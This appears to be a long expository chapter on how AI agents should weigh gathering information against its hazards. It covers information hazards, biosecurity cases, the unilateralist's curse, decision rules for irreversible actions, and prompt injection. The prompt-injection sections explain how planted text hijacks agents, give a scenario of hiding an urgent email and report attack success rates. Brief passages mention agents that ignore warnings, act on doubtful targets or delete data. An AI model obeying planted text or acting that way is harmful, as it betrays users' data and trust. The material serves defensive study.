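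If there are no suitable records, the agent can leave some cases alone as a control group. The library could post its forecast only every other week. It would see about 20 people in one set of weeks and 10 in the other, unless people who saw last week's forecast came back for the next talk. A control group works best when the agent's influence is large, since a small influence can take thousands of cases to detect.

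The agent can also estimate its influence and include it in the forecast. If a forecast of 10 brings 15 people and a forecast of 16 brings 18, each person added to the forecast raises attendance by half a person. The agent can then solve f = 10 + f/2 and forecast 20. This works only if the response is a straight line, and it would fail badly in the school example. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster that knows the response well enough to simulate it can do all its retraining in the simulation. Otherwise, it has to explore the full range of responses to find the optimal forecast, and some of the forecasts it tries will mislead people who rely on them.

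Sometimes a biased answer is good enough. If a library needs a bigger room only when more than 40 people come, it doesn't matter whether the true demand is 10 or 20. Similarly, models that scored higher on OpenAI's test of respect for warnings tended to do better in real use. A company could therefore use the test to help choose between two models, even though the scores are a poor estimate of how often the chosen model will ignore a warning.

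## Information that is dangerous to hold or to read

An agent that corrects for its own influence, as the library's forecaster can, may get an accurate answer without disturbing anyone, but the answer can still be dangerous. It may help other people do damage, or it may come with text that someone planted to take control of the agent.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Possible spread matters for AI agents because a finding can leak even if the agent has told nobody about it.

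Some of Bostrom's types depend on how much detail the information contains. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard needs no details, because a skilled developer who learns that something is possible may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which known facts are especially useful for doing harm, which saves a person who wants to do damage most of the work of searching through a huge number of options.

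Agents can easily create attention hazards, because much of their work is collecting and sorting public facts. If a power company asks an agent to rank 500 published weaknesses in its equipment by how much damage each could do, the ranking is new information, and an attacker would want the top five entries. An agent that only checks whether each weakness is already public will find nothing to hold back.

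Hiding something clumsily can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An agent that writes "I have left out the most serious weakness" may also draw attention to that weakness.

Information can also endanger whoever has it. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard. Two doctors refused to sign a false death certificate for Stalin's wife, and a Soviet court later sentenced them to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. An AI agent doesn't face that risk, but every password or trade secret it stores makes it a more attractive target for thieves.

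Bostrom thinks it is often best to ignore an information hazard, because the benefits of the information can far outweigh the hazard and ignorance has its own dangers. This surely applies to most of what agents look up.

### Why a finding is hard to take back

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody and changed his mind only when war broke out, according to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

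Rotblat could keep his secret because it was in his head, but an AI agent's search results and written reasoning usually go into a log. The agent may also save the finding in a memory file that it reads at the start of later tasks, and include it in a report that people forward to each other. Backup systems may then copy all of these. Suppose each stored copy has an independent 2% chance per year of reaching someone who shouldn't have it. Over ten years, a single copy has an 18% chance of leaking, and five copies have a 64% chance of at least one leak.

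Investigators need logs to find out what an agent did, so limiting who can read them and setting a date for deleting them are more practical than erasing everything immediately.

The agent has to consider the danger before it looks, because ignoring a hazardous finding afterwards doesn't remove the copies. The risk of a leak therefore lowers the value of every act in the grid behind Good's theorem. An agent can't know exactly what it will find, but it can often tell what kind of answer a question calls for, and it may be able to ask a safer question. For example, someone deciding whether to replace a lock needs to know that thieves can pick it, but doesn't need to know how they do it.

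### Toxic molecules

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published an experiment in which they changed a drug-design AI model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug discovery. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers made none of the molecules and published the result as a warning, without the operational details.

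According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but it did not show that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. In Bostrom's terms, Urbina's team released an idea hazard and held back the data hazard. The experiment had no physical side effects, so an agent that checked only for those would have classified it as safe.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that biological AI models can increasingly predict results that used to require animal experiments, including results about viruses that could cause a pandemic. The need for a laboratory and trained staff limited who could do those experiments.

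### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to redesign a known toxin. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), reports that they sent the new sequences to four DNA companies and that nearly all of the sequences passed the screening. At a workshop that October, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

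A larger group then worked with the companies on a fix. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the software could not reliably detect redesigned sequences and reported that they had developed and deployed patches. The patched software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The designs were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would work.

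The journal *Science* published the study about two years after the first test. The general finding is public, but a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. It grants access in tiers, and the more hazardous the material, the more strictly it checks who is asking and why. A company building a new screening tool can therefore request the details without them being made public.

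Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent discovers a weakness and that an attack using it would do 100 units of damage. If the agent publishes the finding at once, there is a 30% chance that someone attacks before a fix is ready. If it says nothing, nobody fixes the weakness, and there is a 20% chance that an attacker discovers it independently. If it privately tells the people who can fix it, the chance of an attack falls to 5%. The expected damage is then 30 with publication, 20 with silence and 5 with private disclosure. An agent that compared only publication and silence would miss the best option.

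### Controls on hazardous results

Journals have had some controls for more than twenty years. After two controversial biology papers appeared in the early 2000s, a group of journals agreed to screen submissions for information that people could easily misuse and to seek outside advice on it.

AI companies now also restrict what their models will help with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions.

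Such filters can also hinder legitimate work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that the filters on an earlier version seemed quite sensitive. When they blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, but the people affected may include a large share of the biologists and security researchers who work on defenses.

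### The unilateralist's curse

If several agents have the same dangerous finding, any one of them can release it. Suppose that releasing it would be harmful and that each of N agents independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one agent releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten agents each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It affects even agents that want only the common good and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

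In the model, each agent's estimate of the release's value is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it is positive. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

The agents can correct for this without talking to each other. An agent's choice to release matters only if all the others have decided against it, which is a sign that the agent's estimate is too high. If good and bad releases are equally common, each of the four agents should release only when its estimate is above about 1, rather than above 0. If the true value is −1, this lowers the chance of a wrong release from 50% to about 9%. If the true value is +1, there is still a 94% chance that at least one agent will release.

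If the agents can communicate, a majority vote works well too. But AI agents are often copies of a single model, so their errors are not independent. The table compares three groups of ten agents, where each agent is wrong 5% of the time.

| Ten agents | At least one wrongly releases | A majority wrongly favors release |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 40% | 0.0003% |
| Copies with a shared blind spot | 10% | 3.8% |
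| Copies that always agree | 5% | 5% |

In the blind-spot example, each copy has an even chance of mistakenly releasing the finding in the same 10% of cases and makes no mistakes in the rest. This is probably the most realistic of the three examples, because language models choose their words partly at random. In replays, Anthropic's research model usually but not always repeated its mistake about the internet, so its copies neither agreed perfectly nor made independent mistakes.

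Using copies therefore weakens the curse but makes voting much less useful. A company that runs ten different models should have them vote rather than let any one of them release a finding alone. Giving each model a veto has the opposite problem, since ten independent agents that each wrongly object 5% of the time would block 40% of good releases.

### The case for openness

Secrecy keeps information from defenders as well as attackers. The DNA companies could not have fixed the weakness in their software without hearing about it. Bostrom cites Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people with access to secrets gain status from that access and so are quick to see publication as dangerous. Kantrowitz thought openness would make a country stronger even militarily.

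Bostrom and colleagues also discuss people who defied their peers and seem to have been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favor conformity, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But they reply that we may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that a fair vote might include outsiders.

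I think the historical argument is stronger for exposing wrongdoing than for publishing dangerous technical details. The public had to see the Pentagon Papers for the leak to have its effect, but the DNA companies could fix their software without the public seeing the toxin sequences. Bostrom and colleagues' example of the hydrogen bomb is harder to judge. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive* magazine pieced together how the bomb works and published it because they believed secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Public debate about nuclear weapons was valuable, but it is not clear that it required publishing the mechanism.

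### Text that attacks its reader

Bostrom's list also includes information system hazards, in which an input makes a computer system misbehave. One example is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text planted in a web page, email or file. This example doesn't fit Bostrom's general definition very well, because the text need not be true. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that such text can make an agent mishandle its user's data or permissions.

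These attacks are possible because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a page as one sequence of text. Developers train models to obey the user and to treat the page only as information, but this training is not completely reliable.

Good's theorem assumes that an agent will still choose well after it looks at new information. Planted text can undermine this assumption, and a successful prompt injection violates it completely because the attacker chooses the agent's next action.

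Let v be the value of reading a page, r the chance that it contains an attack, s the chance that the attack works, and H the harm if it does. Reading the page is then worth

v − r · s · H

Suppose v is 1, r is 1% and H is 1,000. If attacks work 2% of the time, reading the page is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If they work 20% of the time, reading it is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent should not read the page.

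The risk also grows with the number of sites an agent visits. If one site in a thousand contains an attack, a research agent that visits 100 sites to answer a question has a 9.5% chance of loading at least one.

The user may never find out that an attack worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most attacks had to stay hidden to count as successful. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks ordinary, and the user misses the deadline.

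In that competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants got Opus 4.5 to do what they wanted at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attackers could see the whole conversation in advance, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. An agent that reads thousands of pages a day would still be at risk from an attack that works 0.5% of the time.

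### How often attacks succeed now

Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although researchers had reported success rates as high as 98% on older models. In July 2026 Anthropic published results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, on which Claude Opus 5 did better than any other model tested (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. However, if the true success rate were 2%, attacks would still fail in all 129 scenarios about 7% of the time.

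In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that stronger attackers can still get through. They used AI models to search for attacks in 100 scenarios, learning from each failed attempt. They switched off the product's extra defenses, such as filters, to test its models alone.

| Test | Model under attack | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
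|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |
| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 320 | 90% |
| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Kimi K3 | 320 | 99% |

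The two tests are not directly comparable, because Google DeepMind's attackers had many more attempts. They also needed only to make the model take an action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring job. A model that would refuse an obviously harmful action may still do this.

The results depend heavily on the attacker. In the DeepMind rows of the table, the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Argon, it did not succeed in any of the scenarios within 150 attempts. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people had devised for Gray Swan's competition worked on recent Gemini models. A low score therefore shows that a model resists the attackers in that test, but the next generation of models may be better at attacking.

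How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Even an attack that fails can do some harm. On the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average without defenses, but only 8.4% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. Even so, that model completed 52.6% of its tasks when attacks were present, compared with 75.0% when they were not. Models can also mistake genuine text for planted text, as OpenAI's models apparently did with a warning.

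Attacks that work on AI models are hazardous information, and researchers release them in tiers too. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones. They gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and government institutes in the UK and the US the complete set.

This caution makes testing harder for defenders. Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce only one adaptive attack tool from earlier research, because most researchers had kept their code private. On 80 older scenarios, with the product's defenses switched on, the public tool succeeded in 2 and their own method in 6. A company that tested its agent with only the public tool would probably underestimate the risk.

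### Separating reading from acting

Better training lowers s, the chance that an attack works. A company can also lower H, the harm a successful attack can do, by designing the agent so that outside text can't control its actions. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because some attacks, with only small changes, worked on many models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a conference date in an email and add it to their calendar. One model, the planner, receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a list of steps: open the email, find the date, create a calendar entry. Another model, the reader, receives the email but has no tools. Ordinary software checks that the reader's answer is a date before creating the calendar entry.

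If the email contains an attack, the reader may return the wrong date. But it can't send the user's files, because it has no tool for sending them and the plan contains no such step. Suppose this restriction lowers H in the earlier calculation from 1,000 to 10. Then even if attacks work 20% of the time, reading the page is worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, almost as much as if there were no attacks.

A wrong answer can still do harm. If the plan is to pay an invoice, an attacker only needs to make the reader return the wrong account number, and checking that the account is valid wouldn't catch the error. Values like this have to be confirmed by a person or against a trusted record.

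Separating the reader from the planner is also difficult when the next step depends on what the agent reads. A coding agent has to see an error message before it can decide on a fix, and a user may ask an assistant to deal with whatever an email requests. If the reader passes free text back to the planner, that text can carry an attack. The agent then needs narrow permissions, and someone should approve any action that it can't undo. Approving actions one at a time may not be enough. Kurakin and colleagues warn that steps that look harmless individually can add up to an attack.

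## When the agent's models disagree about the probe

An agent about to take an action it can't undo may have several plausible models of the situation (accounts of the facts, not language models), and the action may be harmless under some of them and disastrous under others. The obvious response is to find out which model is right. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) implements this with a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The program lists the plausible states of the world and lets the agent act only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise, it looks for a probe that could rule out the states in which the action would do harm. If no probe is worth running, the agent waits, asks for approval or gives up.

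In one example, an agent reads in its stored notes that a folder is disposable and that a certain address should receive a message when the job is done. But the folder may now hold shared results, and someone may have planted the address. The agent can check who owns the folder and look up the address, while asking "are you sure?" may not resolve either doubt.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the program on simulated cases in which an agent's memory was out of date, contradictory or planted, or its permissions had changed:

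| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Act only if safe in every plausible state | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| The same, with up to two probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

With probes, the agent no longer had to hold back, and it was about as safe as before. The simulation was deliberately simple, so its figures don't predict how real agents would perform.

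The program checks each action against every plausible state, but it assumes that probes have few side effects and gives each one a single cost that doesn't depend on the state. This is reasonable for reading a file's owner, but not for a ping sweep, which is harmless on an office network but can make a robotic arm swing in a factory. If an agent doesn't know which kind of network it is on, its models disagree about the effects of the probe as well as those of the action.

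### Beliefs without a single number

Good's theorem assumes that an agent has one probability for each event. An agent has imprecise probabilities if a set of probability functions represents its beliefs better than any single one. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives the example of two defensible reviews of the medical evidence that disagree. Averaging them would produce a single number, but the evidence doesn't determine how much weight each review should get.

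More evidence usually narrows such a set, but it can also widen it. In dilation, an agent's probability for some event becomes less precise whatever it observes. Bradley and Steele show this with a second version of their urn bet. The coin toss and the payoffs (3 for a winning bet on black, −1 for a losing one) are the same, but the agent now knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black. If X holds k black marbles, Y holds 10 − k, so the probability of black is

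0.5 × k/10 + 0.5 × (10 − k)/10 = 0.5

This is the same for every k, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 under all the agent's models. Now suppose the agent learns that the coin picked X. The probability of black is k/10, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet is worth anywhere from −1 to 3. The same happens if the coin picked Y. Either way, the agent had a precise estimate of the bet's value, and after learning a true and relevant fact it has almost no idea what the bet is worth.

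Some philosophers think this proves that imprecise probabilities are a mistake. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, reply that the effect can occur only if the agent's evidence leaves open some connection between what it observes and what it wants to know. In the urn case, the urn and the marble's color are probably connected, but the agent doesn't know in which direction. If it knew they were independent, learning which urn it was would not change its probabilities for the marble's color.

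Dilation also depends on how the agent updates its beliefs. The usual method is to update each probability function separately. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that an imprecise model requires choosing an updating rule, and that these rules can also produce the opposite problem, contraction, in which beliefs become more precise whatever the agent learns. Contraction is no less strange than dilation, since the agent could have become more confident without looking.

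### Paying not to know

How much dilation matters depends on how the agent chooses when its models disagree. One well-known rule, gamma-maximin, is to pick the act with the highest worst-case expected value across the models. In the second urn case, an agent following this rule bets if it doesn't look, because the bet is worth 1 under every model. If it looks, the bet's worst expected value is −1, so it declines and gets 0. The agent would therefore give up any amount below 1 to avoid finding out which urn the coin picked.

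This is odd, because looking is the better choice under each model on its own. Bradley and Steele compare the set of models to a committee. One member, Mrs. Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in X. If she were in charge, she would look, then bet if the urn was X and decline if it was Y, a plan she values at 1.5. Mr. White is sure that they are all in Y, and he would also look and expect 1.5. But neither is in charge, and both know that the committee will decline the bet after looking, whichever urn it finds, so both vote not to look.

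The agent could avoid this by planning to bet regardless of what it saw, but it would have to stick to the plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) describes this problem as time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan before looking can differ from the best choice afterwards.

Ignoring the evidence can be much better than using it badly. Suppose a doctor knows that 90% of patients with a certain symptom have a certain disease, and then sees a test result whose connection with the disease is completely unknown. Under the usual updating method, the probability of disease could now be almost anything. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) analyzes a problem of this form, in which an agent that guards against the worst case decides by tossing a coin. It is right half the time, but would have been right 90% of the time by ignoring the test.

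Gamma-maximin doesn't always undervalue information. Iskandar describes a choice between two acts, each of which gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. The agent has no idea which state is true. No single probability makes perfect information worth more than 1, but a gamma-maximin agent values it at 2, because it raises the guaranteed payoff from −1 to 1. (If the agent could choose between the acts by tossing a coin, it could guarantee an average of 0 without looking, and the value would fall to 1.)

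Iskandar also proves that perfect information never has negative value under this rule. In the second urn case, the agent would benefit from learning the marble's color, since it would then win 3 half the time and lose nothing. The harm comes from a partial clue that has opposite implications under different models. An agent whose models disagree should therefore prefer a probe whose result would have the same implications under all of them.

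### A rule that allows either choice

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, the non-dominated-set rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every model. In the second urn case, the agent may bet or decline after looking, since each is better under some models.

Before looking, the agent doesn't know which of these it will do. Under Mrs. Black's model, a bet on X is worth 3, a bet on Y is worth −1, and declining is worth 0. Averaged over the two urns, looking could be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on what the agent chooses afterwards. Not looking is worth 1, which is more than some of these values and less than another. The rule therefore permits the agent to look or to refuse, even if it must give up a small amount to refuse.

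Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires an agent to refuse free evidence. For each of the agent's models, the rule permits the act that is best under that model, whatever the evidence turns out to be. If the agent always chose that act, then by Good's theorem, looking at the evidence would be worth at least as much under that model as not looking. So refusing is not certain to be better under any of the models.

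Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that an agent with imprecise probabilities may in effect accept a loss to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele think that even the best plausible decision rules permit the agent to refuse such evidence, though they never require it to. Anyone who finds even this permission irrational can reject imprecise probabilities altogether, but Bradley and Steele regard that as a last resort.

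In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) argues that an agent can value evidence in another sense, by treating its better-informed self as an expert. Suppose an agent has a default act and one alternative, and someone offers it a sealed box. The box contains the alternative if the agent's informed self would prefer it to the default under every model, and the default otherwise. Molinari proves that an agent with imprecise probabilities should prefer the box to the default whenever the box has some chance of containing the alternative. In the second urn case, the box always contains the default, because learning the urn never gives the agent a definite preference.

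This suggests a practical way around the urn problem. Before it looks, the agent makes betting its default, and it switches only to an option that is better under every model. It then looks, finds no such option, and bets. Its expected payoff is still 1, and it has no reason to pay to avoid looking.

### Staying put unless every model agrees

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of this kind in 1986, in a paper republished as Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. In this theory, a person prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability function in their set. If the functions rank the options differently, the person has no preference. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer something else.

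Someone who chooses arbitrarily between options they can't rank might pay a little to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up where they started with less money. Inertia prevents this by requiring every swap to be an improvement under every model. Bewley says that inertia is compatible with rationality but not required by it. For an AI agent, a stronger reason to adopt inertia is that keeping the status quo is often safer.

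Applied to an agent, this gives the unanimity rule, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for an action that is better under every plausible model. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder to free up space and has three models of what is in it. The folder contains temporary files under the scratch model, copies of files stored elsewhere under the duplicate model, and the only copies of files that people are using under the live model. Deleting it is worth 10 under the scratch and duplicate models and −20 under the live model, compared with 0 for leaving it alone.

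The agent could first do a dry run, which reveals which model is right at a loss of 1 in time. Or it could do a trial deletion, removing part of the folder to see whether anything breaks. This also reveals the right model and takes no noticeable time, but it does 5 in damage if the files are live. After either probe, the agent deletes the folder only if that is safe.

| Option | Scratch | Duplicate | Live | Worthwhile if the chance of "live" is below |
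|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Delete it now | +10 | +10 | −20 | 33% |
| Dry run first | +9 | +9 | −1 | 90% |
| Trial deletion first | +10 | +10 | −5 | 67% |

The unanimity rule forbids deleting the folder now, which seems right. But it also forbids the dry run, because the dry run's value is −1 in the live model. If the files are certainly live, the dry run can only confirm this, and the agent will leave the folder alone, as it would have without looking. Checking has no value in any model where the answer is certain, so even a tiny penalty for checking is enough for a veto. Under Bewley's strict version, even a dry run with no penalty would be forbidden, because in the live model it would be only as good as the status quo, not better.

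The scratch and duplicate models are just as certain, so under them the agent would do best to delete the folder immediately. The dry run still scores +9 under them because it is compared with leaving the folder alone, and the live model's veto has ruled out deleting it now.

The last column shows how much the agent can give up because of this veto. An agent that assigned a single probability to the live model would find the dry run worthwhile whenever that probability was below 90%. Under the unanimity rule, the agent gives up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the live model is quite unlikely.

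### Tolerating a small loss

One remedy is to let the agent take a probe if it is a gain under at least one model and loses no more than some small amount under any model. With a tolerance of 2, the agent can do the dry run, which loses at most 1. It still can't do the trial deletion, which might lose 5, or delete the whole folder. Once the dry run has ruled out the live model, deleting the folder is the right choice under both the scratch and duplicate models, so the original rule allows it.

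The tolerance has to be in the same units as the harm, and it protects only against harms that a model has estimated correctly. If the trial deletion could crash a hospital's database, a loss of 5 is the wrong entry in the table, and no choice of tolerance will correct it.

Small losses also add up. Losing 1 on each of twenty-one dry runs would exceed the 20 at stake in the deletion. An agent could also split the trial deletion into five steps that each do 1 in damage, which would keep every step within the tolerance. The agent also can't count on being wrong about some folders and right about others. If the files in one folder are live because the test system shares its storage with the real one, the files in the other folders may well be live for the same reason.

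The agent therefore also needs a limit on its total losses. With a limit of 10, it could do at most ten such dry runs before it had to stop or ask someone. It should keep a separate total for each model, because only one of them can be right. If ten probes each lose 1 under the live model and nothing under the duplicate model, and ten others do the reverse, the worst case is a loss of 10, not 20.

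Limits on probability need the same treatment. At the 2.6% rate of unsafe actions in Akewar and Ranjan's simulation, an agent that handled 50 independent cases would have a 73% chance of taking at least one.

### When the models are themselves uncertain

The live model blocked the dry run because it gave the files a 100% chance of being live. Real models rarely assign such extreme probabilities. Suppose the agent's models differ only in the probability that the files are live, which is 10% in two of them and 85% in another. Deleting the folder is still worth 10 if the files aren't live and −20 if they are.

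| Option | 10% chance that the files are live | 85% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 | 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 20 = −15.5 |
| Dry run first | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = +8 | 0.15 × 10 − 1 = +0.5 |
| Trial deletion first | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = +8.5 | 0.15 × 10 − 0.85 × 5 = −2.75 |

The dry run now scores higher than both deleting the folder and leaving it alone under every model, so it passes the unanimity rule without any tolerance. It would fail only if a model put the chance of live files at 90% or more. The trial deletion still fails the rule, even with a tolerance of 2.

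Iskandar's results explain this pattern. The value of perfect information, compared with the best choice the agent could make without it, is zero under any model that is certain either way and highest at some probability in between. In this example it peaks at about 6.7, when the chance of live files is one in three and the agent is indifferent between deleting the folder and leaving it alone. It falls to 2 when the chance is 10% and to 1.5 when the chance is 85%.

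Iskandar proves that the lowest value of information always occurs at one of the extreme models. An agent that has checked the 10% and 85% models therefore knows that a full answer is worth at least 1.5 under any model in between, and that a dry run costing 1 is worthwhile under all of them. Checking only the extreme models may not find the highest value, however. In Iskandar's worked medical example, perfect information is worth at most £349 under the extreme models but £514 under a mixture of them.

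The shortcut of checking only the extreme models can also fail when a probe gives only part of the answer. In another of Iskandar's examples, such a probe is worth nothing under either extreme model but about 0.36 under one in between. An agent using the shortcut would wrongly conclude that the probe was useless.

### Is the rule too cautious?

A fair criticism of the unanimity rule is that it leads to paralysis. The more models an agent considers, the more likely it is that one of them wrongly rules out the probe, as in a group of agents that each have a veto. An agent could therefore become less useful as it got better at imagining what might go wrong. Similarly, Bewley expects that investors would be unlikely to take up a new opportunity that was hard to evaluate.

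Inaction also isn't always safe. Suppose an intruder is copying a company's files, and under one of the agent's models, doing nothing loses 25 while disconnecting the server loses 20. Disconnecting is then 5 better than doing nothing, but an agent that counted only the harm its actions cause would veto it and let the larger loss happen.

At present, though, AI agents seem to err much more often in the other direction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines whether agents based on language models refrain from acting when they should. In the 25 cases it reviews in detail, the most common failure was a bias toward action, in which an agent carried out some interpretation of an instruction when it should have pointed out that the instruction might not make sense. Some models went ahead even after reading explicit warnings. The unanimity rule would also have stopped Mythos 5, which had estimated a 5%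 chance that its target was real.

Caution is most justified for actions that can't be undone and least justified for probes that can do little harm. Akewar and Ranjan's agent held back in more than half of cases when it could only act or wait, and in none when it could also probe. Much of the paralysis therefore comes from applying the same veto to a dry run as to a deletion, and a small tolerance with a limit on total losses removes that part of the paralysis. In the remaining cases, every informative probe is dangerous under some plausible model, so holding back or handing over to a mentor is a reasonable response to the evidence.

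Deciding which models count as plausible is a harder problem. Akewar and Ranjan score each candidate state by how well it fits the evidence, and use past cases to set a cutoff that keeps the true state at least, say, 95% of the time. The chance of an unsafe action is then at most 5% plus the chance that the true state was never among the candidates. That second chance is hard to estimate because it depends on what the agent has failed to think of. PocketOS's agent apparently considered only one model, in which deleting the volume was harmless, so the unanimity rule would have approved the deletion.

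## How to weigh a probe against its hazards

An agent that does suspect a volume or folder is in use still has to decide how to find out, and some ways of finding out are much riskier than others. To compare them, it can start with the value of the information and subtract everything the probe might cost:

Net value = V − C − S − R − K

V is the value of the information, and C is the time and money spent on the probe itself. S is the expected harm from side effects, R is the expected loss from other people's responses, and K is the expected harm from reading or holding the answer. S, R and K are averages, so a 10% chance of doing 30 in damage counts as 3.

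A probe can have a positive net value and still be a bad choice, because a safer source may give the same answer. The agent therefore has to compare each probe with the next safest source and count only the extra information the probe provides.

### A table that may be in use

Suppose an agent is tidying up a company's database and finds a table that looks abandoned but has a 10% chance of still being in use. Deleting the table gains 5 if it is unused and loses 200 if it is used, so deleting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 200 = −15.5, compared with 0 for leaving it alone.

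The agent could disable the table for a while and see who complains, which system administrators call a scream test. If the table is in use, the outage does 30 in damage. The agent could instead read the access logs, which costs 0.2 but misses one use in twenty. Or it could ask the table's owner, who knows the answer but whose time costs 1.

| Option | Value of the information | Direct cost | Expected side effects | Net value |
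|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the table | 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Read the logs | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Ask the owner | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

A complete answer is worth 4.5 because the agent then deletes the table only when it is not in use, which is 90% of the time, and gains 5. The logs are worth 1 less, or 3.5, because there is a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance that the table is in use but its use doesn't appear in the logs, in which case the agent deletes it and loses 200.

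An agent that compared the scream test only with leaving the table alone would run it, since its net value of 1.5 is more than 0. Compared with reading the logs, the scream test provides 1 more in information but adds 2.8 more in hazard, so it is the worse choice. Asking the owner also provides 1 more in information than the logs and adds only 0.8 more in hazard.

The difference between asking and reading the logs is so small that an agent shouldn't spend long choosing between them. Either one beats deleting the table immediately by about 19.

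### When the ranking changes

The best probe depends on how likely the table is to be in use. If the other numbers stay the same, the ranges are:

| Chance that the table is in use | Best single option |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Disable the table |
| 1% to 8% | Read the logs |
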